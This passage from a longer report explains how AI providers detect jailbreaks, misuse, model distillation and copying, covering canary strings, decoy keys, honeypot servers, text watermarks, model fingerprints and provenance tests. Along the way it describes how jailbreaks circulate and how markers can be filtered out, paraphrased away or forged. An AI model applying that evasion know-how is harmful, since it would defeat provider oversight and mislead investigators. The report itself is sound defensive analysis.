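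Testing can also show that a claimed jailbreak works but gives attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. Researchers at Amazon reported the bypass that led the US government to restrict Fable 5 in June. Anthropic confirmed that their method made the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, demonstrate how to exploit one. But when Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, including much weaker ones, they could do them too.

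Anthropic has since opened a programme for researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws. It also said in its June post that it was creating a team to monitor important reporting channels around the clock. Researchers' submissions are usually more useful to a provider than a forum advertisement because researchers have a reason to include an example and explain how to reproduce the result.

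### When outside evidence arrives late

A provider may have deleted the earliest evidence of a technique by the time the public hears about it. The table compares the dates for the two Cato Networks cases.

| What appeared on a forum | When it appeared | Public report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool built on Grok | February 2025 | 24 June 2025 | about four to five months |
| Trim's tutorial | 13 or 31 March 2026 | 21 July 2026 | 130 or 112 days |
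| Trim's product | 21 June 2026 | 21 July 2026 | 30 days |

A provider that kept logs for 30 days and first heard of Trim from Maor's article could have searched back only to the day the product appeared. It would have missed everyone who tried the tutorial in the spring and then stopped. Security companies may warn a provider privately before they publish, so the real delay can be shorter than the one in the table.

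Sometimes the first outside evidence is the harmful material itself. In January 2024, sexually explicit fake images of Taylor Swift spread on the social network X, where one post received more than 45 million views before X removed it. Reporters at the technology news site 404 Media traced the images to a Telegram group whose members shared prompts for Microsoft's image generator.

The reporters had strong evidence that a technique was in circulation, because they could see members sharing prompts. They could be less certain that Microsoft's tool had made any particular picture, since the group also used other software. Microsoft said that it could not reproduce the explicit images and had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its filters, but it strengthened them anyway. Failure to reproduce an image is fairly weak evidence that the tool didn't make it, because the same prompt can produce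 different pictures and investigators may not have the exact wording.

Victims are often the last to learn of the abuse. People who appear in fake images usually have no account with the provider and may learn of the pictures only after thousands of strangers have seen them. Others never realise that they are being deceived. Over two weeks in April 2026, at least 25,000 people exchanged messages with AI characters on the dating apps that Anthropic investigated. The company behind the apps advertised its service as fully human and hired real people for video calls to make the claim more convincing. Its software tracked which users had begun to suspect that they were talking to a bot.

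Complaints from those users could have told Anthropic that the app had promised a real person, which its logs didn't show. Claude's instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and the deception wasn't visible in any single conversation. But suspicious users had no way of knowing that the messages came from Claude, so they were more likely to complain to the app's developer or the store that sold the app.

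Complaints are most useful when they include the original material. A provider can search for the exact text of a message, and an original image file may carry a label identifying the service that made it. Microsoft's service added such a label to the images in the Storm-2139 case, although the group's software could remove it. A screenshot shared across several social networks has usually lost any such label and the image's creation time, so the provider has much less to search for.

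## Evidence planted in advance: canaries, honeypots and watermarks

Providers noticed most of the clues described so far after the event, so they have to estimate how often innocent people would produce the same patterns. A developer can avoid much of that guesswork by planting a marker beforehand, such as a random string in a document or a fake key on a server. A developer who picks the marker at random also sets the chance that someone reproduces it by accident.

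### The arithmetic of planted markers

Suppose a developer plants 100 markers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an innocent match in a rival's product. At least one will match by accident 9.5% of the time, so a single match proves little. Three matches are much stronger evidence. There are 161,700 different groups of three markers, and the chance that all three in a particular group match is one in a billion, so three or more accidental matches happen at most about 1.6 times in 10,000. The exact figure, which subtracts the chances of zero, one and two matches from 1, is 1.5 in 10,000:

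P(3 or more) = 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ − 100 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹⁹ − 4,950 × 0.001² × 0.999⁹⁸ ≈ 0.00015

This is the false-alarm rate to use in Bayes' rule. If a real copier would produce three or more matches half the time, the likelihood ratio is about 3,300. That would raise prior odds of 1 to 399 to about 8 to 1.

The calculation fails if the markers don't match independently. Suppose the developer puts all 100 on one website and somebody republishes the site. A company that trains a model on the republished copy could match every marker without ever visiting the original. The matches would still show where the text came from, but they wouldn't identify who copied it from the original site.

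Markers also lose their value when they leak. Someone who knows them can delete them from stolen data or plant them in an innocent company's data. Even a harmless online discussion that quotes a marker can put it into other developers' training data.

Searching many suspects raises the chance of an accidental match. If the developer checks 1,000 unconnected models, there is a 14% chance that at least one has three or more matches. Requiring four matches would reduce that chance to about 0.4%, but the developer has to choose the threshold before seeing the results.

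### Google's test of Bing

Google used planted markers in 2010 to find out whether Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was copying its results. Search Engine Land's *Google: Bing Is Cheating, Copying Our Search Results* reports that Google's engineers became suspicious that May, when they noticed Bing returning the same pages as Google for unusual misspellings. For "torsoraphy", Google corrected the spelling to "tarsorrhaphy", a medical procedure, and listed a Wikipedia page about it. Bing didn't correct the spelling but still put the same page first. In October, Google found that the two engines' top ten results overlapped much more than before.

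The overlap could have been innocent. Microsoft says in Bing's *Setting the record straight* (2011) that it released a series of big improvements that same October, and two good search engines should often agree on the best page.

Google therefore made up about 100 search terms that almost nobody would ever type, such as "hiybbprqag". It wrote temporary code that put an unrelated page at the top of its results for each term. From 17 December, about 20 engineers searched for the terms on laptops at home and clicked on the top result. They used Microsoft's Internet Explorer with the Bing toolbar and the Suggested Sites feature switched on. By 31 December, some of the planted pages had started to appear on Bing for the same terms. Google counted seven to nine matches, depending on when it checked.

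Since Google had chosen unrelated pages, the chance of a coincidental match was close to zero, and even one or two matches would have been strong evidence that information was passing from Google to Bing. That conclusion holds despite the low success rate, but at that rate Google would probably have missed the connection if it had planted only five terms.

Microsoft disputed Google's interpretation of the matches and denied copying any competitor's results. It said Bing used anonymous click records as one of more than a thousand inputs, and it compared Google's test to click fraud. In Search Engine Land's *Bing: Why Google's Wrong In Its Accusations*, Microsoft's Harry Shum says Bing was "not copying but watching users". By this account, Bing would have learned the planted pages the same way from clicks on any other website.

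The test couldn't rule this out because Google's own engineers had supplied the clicks. Google could have repeated it with made-up terms on an ordinary website's search page. If Bing had learned those too, Microsoft's explanation would have been more convincing.

In *My thoughts on this week's debate*, Google engineer Cutts offers some separate evidence that Microsoft had singled Google out. He points to a paper in which Microsoft researchers worked out how search engines' web addresses record a click on a spelling suggestion, and used this to collect about 3 million corrections. Cutts thinks the addresses included Google's, but the research project doesn't show how Bing's live ranking worked.

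The test also didn't measure how much Bing gained. Bing had almost no signals except the clicks for a nonsense term, but it had many others for a popular search. Cutts acknowledges that Google chose rare terms because they were the easiest to test, and that only Microsoft could say how much the clicks mattered.

Google didn't claim that Microsoft had broken the law, and the publicity may not have changed Microsoft's behaviour. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: Bing Still Using Our Click Data For Ranking* (2012) quotes Google's head of search spam as saying that Bing still appeared to be using the clicks more than a year later.

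### The apostrophes in Genius's lyrics

A few years later, Google was itself suspected of copying. Genius, a website where music fans write down song lyrics, noticed that the lyrics Google displayed above its search results sometimes matched those on its own site character for character. Brodie's *Genius Media Group Inc. v. Google LLC and LyricFind* (2020), a federal judge's ruling, summarises Genius's account of what it did next.

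In August 2016, Genius began mixing curly and straight apostrophes in some of its lyrics. The apostrophes spelled "REDHANDED" when read as the dots and dashes of Morse code. The word takes 22 symbols, so choosing each apostrophe's style at random would reproduce the pattern about once in 4 million attempts. Most people's software uses one style throughout, which would never produce it.

Genius told Google in May 2017 that it had found the pattern in Google's lyrics, and ran a more systematic test in October 2018. The Law Society of Ireland's *It's a rap* (2019) reports that Genius found more than 100 matches. Google replied that it got lyrics from outside providers and did not crawl or scrape websites for them. It identified one provider, the Canadian company LyricFind, as the source of the examples Genius had sent.

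The apostrophes were excellent evidence that the text had come from Genius, but they couldn't show who had copied it. LyricFind could have copied the lyrics itself or obtained them from someone else who had.

The Wall Street Journal published the story in June 2019. According to Genius' *Written Statement for the Record* (2019), which it sent to a congressional committee, the pattern disappeared from Google's lyrics almost as soon as the newspaper contacted Google, but the words stayed the same. Genius suspected that someone was hiding the copying, so it secretly created a second mark that spelled "GENIUS" and divided some of its lyrics into three groups: one with the old mark, one with the new mark and one with both.

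The new mark appeared on Google in lyrics from both groups that contained it, including some songs that had carried both marks, but the old mark never appeared. This is good evidence that the copying continued after the publicity and that someone was removing the mark they knew about. It is weaker evidence of a cover-up, because a lyrics provider might have standardised its apostrophes simply to avoid further embarrassment. Genius could run this test only because it had a mark that nobody else knew about.

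Genius sued Google and LyricFind in December 2019 and lost, but the courts never assessed the marks as evidence. Songwriters and publishers usually own the copyright in lyrics, so Genius couldn't sue for copyright infringement. It sued for breach of its website's terms and unfair competition, among other things. Judge Brodie dismissed the case in August 2020 because these were in substance copyright claims, which can't be brought under state law.

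In March 2022, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the decision in *Genius Media Group Inc. v. Google LLC* (2022). Courts assume at that stage of a case that the plaintiff's facts are true, so better proof of copying would not have helped Genius. The judges also noted that Genius had described deception after the copying, not deception to obtain the lyrics, which were on a public website. Bloomberg Government's *Google's Escape From Genius Lyrics Copying Suit Affirmed* (2022) interprets the ruling to mean that others can generally copy a transcription without the transcriber's permission, unless the transcriber owns the copyright.

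### Canary strings in documents and benchmarks

The simplest marker for AI training data is a canary string, a random identifier placed in a document and used to test whether a model has trained on that document. BIG-bench, a 2022 collection of more than 200 tests for language models, has one in its task files. The string's main purpose is to help honest developers filter the tests out of their training data, since a model trained on the answers gets a misleadingly high score.

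If a model can complete a canary string from its first few characters, the string was almost certainly in its training data. A typical identifier has 32 random letters and digits and more than 10³⁶ possible values, so the model is very unlikely to have guessed it. The developer may well have collected the string by accident. OpenAI said in its 2023 GPT-4 report that parts of BIG-bench had got into the training data by mistake, and left the benchmark out of its results. A model may also learn the string from a web page that discusses it, without seeing any of the tests.

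Failure to complete the string is much weaker evidence. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) explain in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* that models may fail to reproduce text they trained on, and may also produce text they never saw. Using a random string practically rules out that a model will produce it without having seen it, but a model that trained on the string may still fail to reproduce it.

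The developer can run a more sensitive test if it can see the probabilities the model gives to different strings. For each canary, the developer generates 999 other strings in the same way and keeps them secret. A model that has never seen the canary has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving it the highest probability of the thousand. With a different canary in each of 100 documents, this gives the 100 markers in the example above.

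Canaries in internal documents can reveal that an intruder took the documents and that someone trained a model on them. They can also help confirm a claimed jailbreak. If a provider put a unique phrase in a hidden system prompt, it could tell whether a prompt posted on a forum was genuine. Canaries are less useful for detecting extraction, because a distiller collects a model's answers rather than the provider's documents.

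Canaries have almost no effect on honest users, but anyone who knows the string can filter it out, paraphrasing the document usually removes it, and a string that appears only once in a very large dataset may leave no measurable trace.

### Decoy keys, files and servers

A decoy key looks like a working API key but belongs to no customer. A provider can leave one in a code repository or on an internal server and set up an alert for any attempt to use it. If each location has its own key, the alert also shows where the person found it. Thieves in the Storm-2139 case reportedly collected customers' keys from public websites, and decoys on similar sites could detect people who do the same.

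A decoy file works the same way. A developer might store a file that looks like a copy of its newest model's weights in a place where no employee or program needs to open it. An attempt to read it would be a sign that an intruder is looking for weights, and the developer might still have time to protect the real ones.

False alarms are rare because decoys have no legitimate users, but backup software that reads every file in a folder, security scanners that test keys they find online, and curious employees can still cause them. The developer can exclude its own backup software from the alarm, but an intruder who gained control of that software could then read the decoys unnoticed.

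The detection rate depends on how the intruder searches. Suppose 10 of a network's 1,000 files are decoys. An intruder who opens 50 files at random has about a 40% chance of opening at least one decoy, while one who copies everything is certain to trigger an alarm. An employee who already knows where the real weights are may never open a decoy, so a lack of alarms is weak evidence that no insider has taken them. Decoys also don't help detect a distiller who uses ordinary accounts. Customers never encounter decoys, but staff have to maintain them and investigate the alarms.

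A honeypot server is a decoy computer that appears to offer a model to anyone who connects. Some imitate Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models that users sometimes leave exposed to the internet by mistake. GreyNoise, which monitors internet scanning, reported in January 2026 that its imitation Ollama servers had recorded 91,403 attack sessions since October. Pillar Security reported 35,000 sessions on its own honeypots in December and January, and linked the activity to a marketplace that resold access to models.

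The number of sessions is a poor measure of the number of attackers. In GreyNoise's data, two network addresses produced 80,469 sessions in 11 days, or 88% of the total. Whoever used them was looking for servers that would pass requests on to commercial models, and asked harmless questions to see which model answered. GreyNoise thought another part of the traffic probably came from security researchers or people hunting for bugs to report.

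Honeypots mainly reveal people looking for access they can steal or resell. They can also capture a jailbreak that is already circulating if a visitor pastes the whole prompt into a server they think is unmonitored. The provider could then search its own logs for that wording. Honeypots don't detect theft of the provider's weights, and they miss attackers who already have working accounts.

### How a text watermark works

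While canaries and decoys mark a few chosen items, a watermark adds a statistical pattern to the choice of words in nearly everything a model writes.

Language models write one token at a time and usually have several reasonable choices for the next one. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed the best-known watermark design. Before each token, a secret key and the preceding text determine a random set of "green" tokens, and the software makes the model slightly more likely to choose from them. The green set changes constantly, so no particular word becomes noticeably more common, and the text looks ordinary to someone without the key.

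Someone with the key can reconstruct each green set and count how many tokens fall in it. If a fraction γ of the vocabulary is green each time, unmarked text of T tokens should contain about γT green ones. The test measures how far the actual count G exceeds this:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

For example, if half of the vocabulary is green and 130 of a passage's 200 tokens are green, z is 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked passages would score this high. In a 20-token passage, the same 65% share is 13 green tokens, and unmarked text would contain at least that many about 13% of the time.

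### What Anthropic says about Claude's watermark

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that future Claude models would watermark their text to comply with European rules on marking AI-generated content. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* commits the company to marking the output of every model it launches in the EU from 2 August. The text watermark applies worldwide.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. When two words would work equally well, such as "grey" and "overcast" for a cold day, Claude normally picks between them using a random number. The watermark generates that number from a key and the few preceding words. Claude still picks each word about as often as before, but someone with the key can check whether the sequence of choices matches it.

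Anthropic says this has no practical effect on quality, cost or speed. In internal tests, it found no effect on content, creativity or readability. Google DeepMind also used the method on some of Gemini's real traffic and found no statistically significant difference in how users rated the answers.

Anthropic says in its announcement that the watermark can only indicate how likely it is that Claude was involved in a text. The absence of a watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text, and its presence doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. The watermark contains nothing that identifies a user, an organisation or a conversation.

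Anthropic also doesn't claim that the watermark can detect distillation. If investigators found marked text in a rival's training data, the watermark would be evidence that Claude wrote it but wouldn't identify the account that collected it. To find the account, Anthropic would have to match the text to stored conversations, if it still had them. The watermark is also sparse in factual passages and code, where Claude has fewer choices about what to write next, and code is one of the things distillers want most. Long explanations in ordinary language can carry more of the watermark.

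The main drawback for honest users is that their own work may carry the mark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a press office that asks Claude to tidy up or translate a human-written press release. Anthropic says that light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's words to detect, but that a translation carries the watermark because Claude chooses every word. Someone who correctly detects the watermark could therefore still assume that no person wrote the original.

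According to Anthropic, light editing probably won't remove the watermark completely, but a full rewrite will. Raschka, an AI researcher who has written about the method, notes that having another model reword the text can remove the watermark but may make the text worse, because that model has no information about which words carry the pattern and has to change many of them.

### Watermarks that survive distillation

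A model distilled from watermarked text may pick up a faint version of the watermark. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) call such text radioactive because it contaminates models trained on it.

Sander and colleagues used Llama 2 to write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, with a watermark that favoured a "green" set of tokens covering a quarter of the vocabulary. They then trained an older model, Llama 1, on six mixtures in which 0% to 100% of the pairs were watermarked. The inherited pattern was too weak for the usual watermark test to detect in Llama 1's writing, so they gave the model watermarked text to read and checked whether it tended to predict green tokens where Llama 2 had favoured them. This requires access to the model's probabilities. To test the case where investigators can see only the model's answers, they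 asked it questions from the watermarked data and scored about 600,000 tokens, which would take roughly 10,000 queries.

The table gives the results as p-values. A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the model had never trained on the marked text.

| What the watermark's owner has | Access to the suspect model's probabilities | Access only to its answers |
|---|---|---|
| A record of the marked text the suspect used | Below 10⁻³⁰ with 1% marked data | Below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% marked data |
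| Only similar marked text | Below 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked data | Below 10⁻⁵ with at least 10% marked data |

The first row would apply to a provider that had linked a campaign's accounts and kept their conversations. The record can include a lot of text that wasn't used to train the suspect model. With 5% marked data and access to the model's probabilities, the p-value was still around 10⁻⁶ when only 0.1% of the owner's stored text had been used.

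The test can go badly wrong if its samples aren't independent. Sander and colleagues first tried the method with only the usual rule against counting repeated word sequences. When they could see only a model's answers, the average p-value was below 10⁻³⁰ even though the model had never trained on watermarked text. That result could have looked like overwhelming evidence against an innocent company. The questions contained the watermark, and the test was counting sequences that the model had picked up from them. Once the researchers excluded those sequences, the average rose to 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected when a model hasn't trained on watermarked text.

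Even a correct p-value only rules out chance as the explanation for a watermark trace. People publish Claude's answers on websites, and a developer who collects web pages for training may absorb the watermark without ever querying Claude. This accidental copying will become more common as more watermarked text reaches the web. A trace would be more suspicious if it were strongest in specialised material that appeared only in answers to suspect accounts.

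How well a model inherits the pattern also depends on how many preceding tokens determine the green set. In one experiment where all the training data was watermarked, the p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ with one preceding token, 10⁻¹⁰ with two and 0.04 with four. Sequences of five tokens recur much less often than pairs, so the new model has fewer chances to learn them. Anthropic says in its announcement that Claude's watermark uses "a few" preceding words but gives no number, so outsiders can't use these results to estimate how much of the watermark a distilled model would keep.

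The evidence is mixed on which watermark designs a model can learn. Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, deliberately trained models to imitate three types of watermark. The models could learn to produce easily detectable marks, but needed far more examples for the types that distort the text least. Claude's watermark belongs to a family designed to avoid such distortion. But Sander and colleagues also tested an earlier member of that family, by Scott Aaronson and Hendrik Kirchner, and found that it carried over at least as well as the green-list design. Both studies came before Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text.

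Gu and colleagues also found that models lose a learned watermark when developers train them further on normal text. Sander and colleagues found that a second round of training on human-written text weakened the trace, raising its p-value from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, but didn't erase it. The results are probably compatible, because Sander and colleagues used a much more sensitive test than checking ordinary output for a watermark.

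Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker could forge a provider's watermark by training a model to imitate it, then produce damaging text that appears to come from the provider. Watermarked text on a forum is therefore not conclusive evidence that someone jailbroke Claude.

### Marks designed for distillation

Providers designed ordinary watermarks to identify text, and a distilled model inherits them only as a side effect. Xu and colleagues designed a mark specifically for distilled models to inherit. They call it a fingerprint, although the provider plants it, unlike the features a model already has.

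An ordinary green-list watermark favours every green token equally, including some that the new model would almost never use. Xu and colleagues use a small stand-in model to estimate which green tokens the new model is already inclined to choose, because these have the most effect on what it learns. For each possible token t, the adjustment is:

Δₜ = qₜ × (1 − L) if the token is green, or −qₜ × L if it is not

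Here qₜ is the probability the stand-in gives to the token, and L is the total probability it gives to all green tokens. If L is 0.5, a green token with a probability of 40% gets an adjustment of 0.2, while one with a probability of 1% gets 0.005. The provider sets the strength of the mark by multiplying all the adjustments by the same number.

To test a suspect model, the provider measures the average probability g that it chooses a green token, over n passages of text. If a fraction γ of the vocabulary is green, the p-value is:

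p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

Suppose γ is 50% and the suspect chooses green tokens 52% of the time. The p-value is 0.45 with 1,000 passages, which is almost no evidence, and about 0.0003 with 10,000.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics, general conversation and programming. In all three, it gave stronger detection than the green-list watermark for the same loss of quality, even when the stand-in and the distilled model were of different types. In one comparison on mathematics, its p-value was 0.01, compared with 0.09 for the green-list watermark. A p-value of 0.01 is still too weak for a search through hundreds of models, but doubling the number of passages would lower it to 0.0001 if the suspect's preference for green tokens stayed the same.

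The quality loss would be hard for a commercial provider to accept. In a test of mixed training data by Xu and colleagues, a model with a strong version of the mark answered only 52% of the mathematics problems correctly, and the green-list version used for comparison scored 47%. Xu and colleagues therefore expect providers to alter answers only for customers they suspect of distillation, which would also affect any honest customers suspected by mistake.

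Marking only some customers' answers also weakens the evidence. A distiller may collect unmarked answers through accounts that the provider hasn't noticed and mix them with the marked ones. In the experiment, both methods became less reliable as the marked share fell, and neither left much of a trace when the share was very small.

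## Comparing a suspect model with your own

A developer that planted no markers can still check a rival's finished model for fingerprints, which are features of a model's behaviour or weights that people can use to recognise it. How much the developer learns depends on its access. It may only be able to chat with the suspect model, it may also see the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens, or it may have the weights.

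A suspect model can resemble the original for three reasons that are easy to confuse: its developer started from a copy of the original's weights, distilled the original into new weights, or trained on the same data, including public web pages that contain one model's answers. If the developer offers only an online service, it could also be relaying requests to the original, as Anthropic says Moonshot did.

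### Models that give the wrong name

Chatbots name the wrong developer so often that when another company's chatbot calls itself Claude, it doesn't prove copying. *Just Ask* (2026) examined 41 models through their online services and found that 11 named the wrong developer. Of those 11, five named OpenAI, four named DeepSeek and four named Anthropic, and some named more than one company.

A suspect model that gives your model's name may be a copy, may have been distilled from your model's answers, or may have learned the name from chatbot transcripts on the web. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) connects one type of confusion, in which a model gives out another service's links or documentation, to general training data that mentions popular services. *STEMMA* (2026) found that models that misidentified their origin mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. People write a lot about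 those companies, so training on public text explains the pattern at least as well as distillation does.

In *Just Ask*, about 10% of the models named Anthropic as their developer, which gives a rough idea of how strong this clue is. If half of all models distilled from Claude would do the same, the likelihood ratio is about 5, which would raise a 5% probability of distillation to about 21%. The true ratio may be higher, because some of the four models that named Anthropic could have been trained on Claude's answers and shouldn't count as innocent. Naming the real developer is weak evidence of innocence, since a developer can easily train a model to do so.

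### Similar style and shared mistakes

A distilled model may also pick up its teacher's way of writing. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the teachers of small models that summarised text, answered questions or followed instructions. Shared words and phrases were unreliable clues to the teacher, but the small models tended to copy their teachers' preferred sequences of parts of speech, such as an adjective followed by two nouns.

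Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, also found that phrase overlap works for only some teachers. Given four candidate teachers, it picked the right one for every model distilled from Llama 3.3 70B, a third of those distilled from Qwen-3-8B and none of those distilled from GPT-OSS-120B. A test like this always picks one of the candidates, even if the real teacher isn't among them.

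Similar answers are weak evidence partly because models are becoming more alike. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) cites research showing that models of different origins often respond almost identically to open-ended prompts.

Shared mistakes are stronger evidence than shared correct answers that two models are related, because models can learn correct answers independently. But unrelated models can also learn the same mistake from the same web page, so an investigator needs to know how often unrelated models agree. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) measures this by giving the same prompts to the suspect, its possible parent and a set of unrelated models. It then tests whether the suspect agrees significantly more often with the possible parent than with the best-matching unrelated model.

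Suppose the suspect gives the same answer as the parent on 400 of 1,000 prompts. If it matches an unrelated model on 380, the difference could easily be chance, but chance isn't a plausible explanation if the closest unrelated model matches on only 200. Even then, the extra matches could come from distillation, or from public text that the unrelated models weren't trained on.

### Testing whether two services run the same model

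A developer that suspects a rival's service of running its model can send both services the same prompts many times and compare the range of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this with MMD, the statistic that Liu and colleagues applied to windows of traffic. The similarity between two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token:

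k(y, y′) = Σᵢ 1{yᵢ = y′ᵢ}

If both services run the same model, answers from different services should be as similar as answers from the same one. With 25 prompts, about ten answers to each and a 5% false-alarm rate, a test of this detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model at a median rate of 77.4%. It told different models apart every time, except for some pairs within Meta's Llama family, which it told apart about 75% of the time.

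Honest services can fail the test because they may compress a model to save money or set it up slightly differently. Gao and colleagues checked 31 commercial services that offered Llama models and found that 11 gave a different range of answers from the weights Meta had released. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that allows for such legitimate differences. It raised no false alarms on 26 ordinary honest services, though with so small a sample the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 11%. With a few hundred requests, it could detect a service that sent only 10% of its traffic to a different model.

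Newer tests are also better at distinguishing closely related models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tested all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another. With 250 requests per check, the substitutes' results were clearly separate from the genuine model's, even within the Claude and DeepSeek families.

In a long conversation, a model that takes over partway through can take on the identity of the model that started it. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) therefore compares the suspect's replies with the official model's replies, given the same conversation history. The test detected 81% of substitutions with closed models and 90 to 100% with models the researchers ran themselves. Its false-alarm rate on long conversations was about 6%.

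Researchers built most of these tests for customers who worry that a service has secretly swapped the model they paid for. A developer checking for copying is instead looking for a match, meaning that the test finds no difference. At a 5% false-alarm rate, Gao and colleagues' test finds a match in 95% of comparisons between identical models and in about 25% of those between similar Llama models. A match therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 4 if the alternative is a close relative, but it is much stronger evidence if the alternative is an unrelated model.

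A convincing match makes distillation and shared data very unlikely, because neither reproduces another model's whole range of answers. But the match would look the same whether the rival copied the weights or is relaying queries to the developer's model. To check for a relay, the developer could send the rival's service a unique phrase and search its own logs for that phrase.

Failure to find a match is only weak evidence that a rival didn't copy your model. Gao and colleagues could usually detect a change in Llama 3 8B after one round of further training on 1,000 examples, so a rival that copied the weights and trained them a little more would appear to have a different model.

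### Finding a teacher from output probabilities

Output probabilities allow a more direct test for distillation. Rawat and colleagues measure how well the suspect predicts each possible teacher's answers, compared with an earlier model from the suspect's own family. The earlier model, called the reference, corrects for answers that are easy for any model to predict. The score is:

score = reference's average loss − suspect's average loss

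Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to each token, so a lower loss means better prediction. Suppose the reference has a loss of 1.2 on Claude's answers and the suspect has a loss of 0.9. The score for Claude is the difference, 0.3. If the score for Gemini is 0.1, the suspect has moved more toward Claude than toward Gemini, compared with the reference.

In experiments with 19 small models, the true teacher scored highest every time. The method also picked DeepSeek-R1 out of ten candidates as the teacher of seven public models that had trained on its outputs. In a separate check, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher.

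The test was much less reliable at deciding whether any of the candidates was the teacher. This requires a threshold for the gap between the top two scores, and the right threshold varies between teachers. Accuracy was 83% when Rawat and colleagues set the threshold using other models with the same teacher, and 61% when they set it without such models. In the second case, they also removed the true teacher from the candidates for each of the 19 models, and the test wrongly identified another candidate as the teacher for five of them.

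Hidden reasoning causes another problem. When the researchers used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, without its reasoning, the method never identified R1 as the teacher. Anthropic could use Claude's full reasoning in such a test, but a rival's model trained only on the summaries Claude shows to users might not have learned to predict the full version.

The reference removes the effect of data that both generations of the suspect's family trained on, but not the effect of text that appeared on the web between them. As with an inherited watermark, a high score therefore shows that the teacher's writing probably got into the training data, but it doesn't show how it got there.

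Rawat and colleagues also examined models whose teachers are unknown. Alibaba's QwQ-32B matched DeepSeek-R1 best. DeepSeek-R1 could have been its teacher, since it came out in January 2025, between the preview of QwQ-32B and the final version. DeepSeek-R1 itself was closest to OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview. The result for OpenAI's GPT-OSS is very uncertain because there was no good reference. The researchers call all these findings preliminary. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distillation, so confirmation from a group with no stake in the dispute would be valuable.

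The same study shows why a small p-value isn't enough to establish that a model was distilled from another. OpenAI's o1 often uses unusual characters, and Rawat and colleagues measured how much a suspect model preferred text that kept them. The preference was 0.057 to 0.073 in four models distilled from o1. It was also statistically significant, at up to 0.037, in three of Google's Gemma 3 models, which the researchers did not expect to be distilled from o1. Testing for significance alone would have flagged all seven.

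Another test uses the order of a model's training data. Models tend to memorize data from later in training better. If the developer shuffled the data at random, an independently trained model has no reason to show the same pattern, even if it trained on the same documents. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tested more than 40 models made by further training open models. In all but six cases, the correlation between how well the model had memorized the data and the original model's data order gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁸ or lower. Such a result is good evidence that shared data alone doesn't explain the match. It doesn't strictly rule out distillation, because the original model's answers may also carry traces of its data order.

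### The signature of a model's final layer

Just before it chooses a token, a language model has a list of d numbers, h. Its final layer, a large table of weights W, converts the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W h

A model might have only 4,096 numbers in the list but 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so the scores can't take every combination of values. They all lie in a small part of the space of possible scores, just as every point on a flat sheet of paper lies in one plane of a room, and W determines which part.

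Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, use this slice as a signature. They find the point in one model's slice that is closest to another model's output and measure the gap, called the residual. The residual is almost zero if the final layers are the same. In a test with saved versions of a small model, an output fitted only the version that produced it, not the versions saved just before and after.

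A match is excellent evidence that two services use the same final layer, so it points to copied weights or a relay. A distilled model learns its own final layer and would not match, however closely it imitated the answers. Even slight further training can change the signature, so the absence of a match rules out little beyond an exact copy.

The later signatures are harder to fake. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) show in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* that a model's scores also lie on a many-dimensional ellipse within the slice. They tested outputs from four well-known open-weight models, and each output was always closest, by several orders of magnitude, to the ellipse of the model that produced it. The test needs only one generated token if the investigator has the probabilities of all the alternatives.

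Few providers still reveal token probabilities, partly because outsiders can use them to work out some of a model's weights. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only the order in which a model ranks the tokens. For each ranking, the test checks whether any input h, a list of numbers, could make the suspect model's final layer produce it. If none could, the ranking came from a different final layer. This would let an outsider check whether allegedly leaked files are genuine.

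This signature is even more delicate. After a single training step that changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, the model could no longer produce any of the full rankings tested. Using the signature can also require long rankings. For one test ranking, it took the top 2,481 tokens to tell the 8-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model from its own chat version.

### Comparing the weights

Weights give the best evidence of copying because training starts from random numbers. Two models trained separately on the same data may learn similar things, but their weights are arranged differently. A model that began as a copy keeps much of the original's arrangement, even after a lot more training.

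*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a test that calculates exact p-values for whether two models were trained independently. The test generates alternative versions of each model that would have been equally likely under independent training, then checks whether the real models are more alike than those versions. The p-values are valid whatever data the models trained on, if certain assumptions about their design and training hold. Among 210 pairs of open-weight models, the test correctly identified every related pair.

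Zhang and Goldstein's method, MDIR, usually begins with the embedding table, which holds a list of n numbers for each token in the vocabulary.

1. It takes the tokens that both models have in common.
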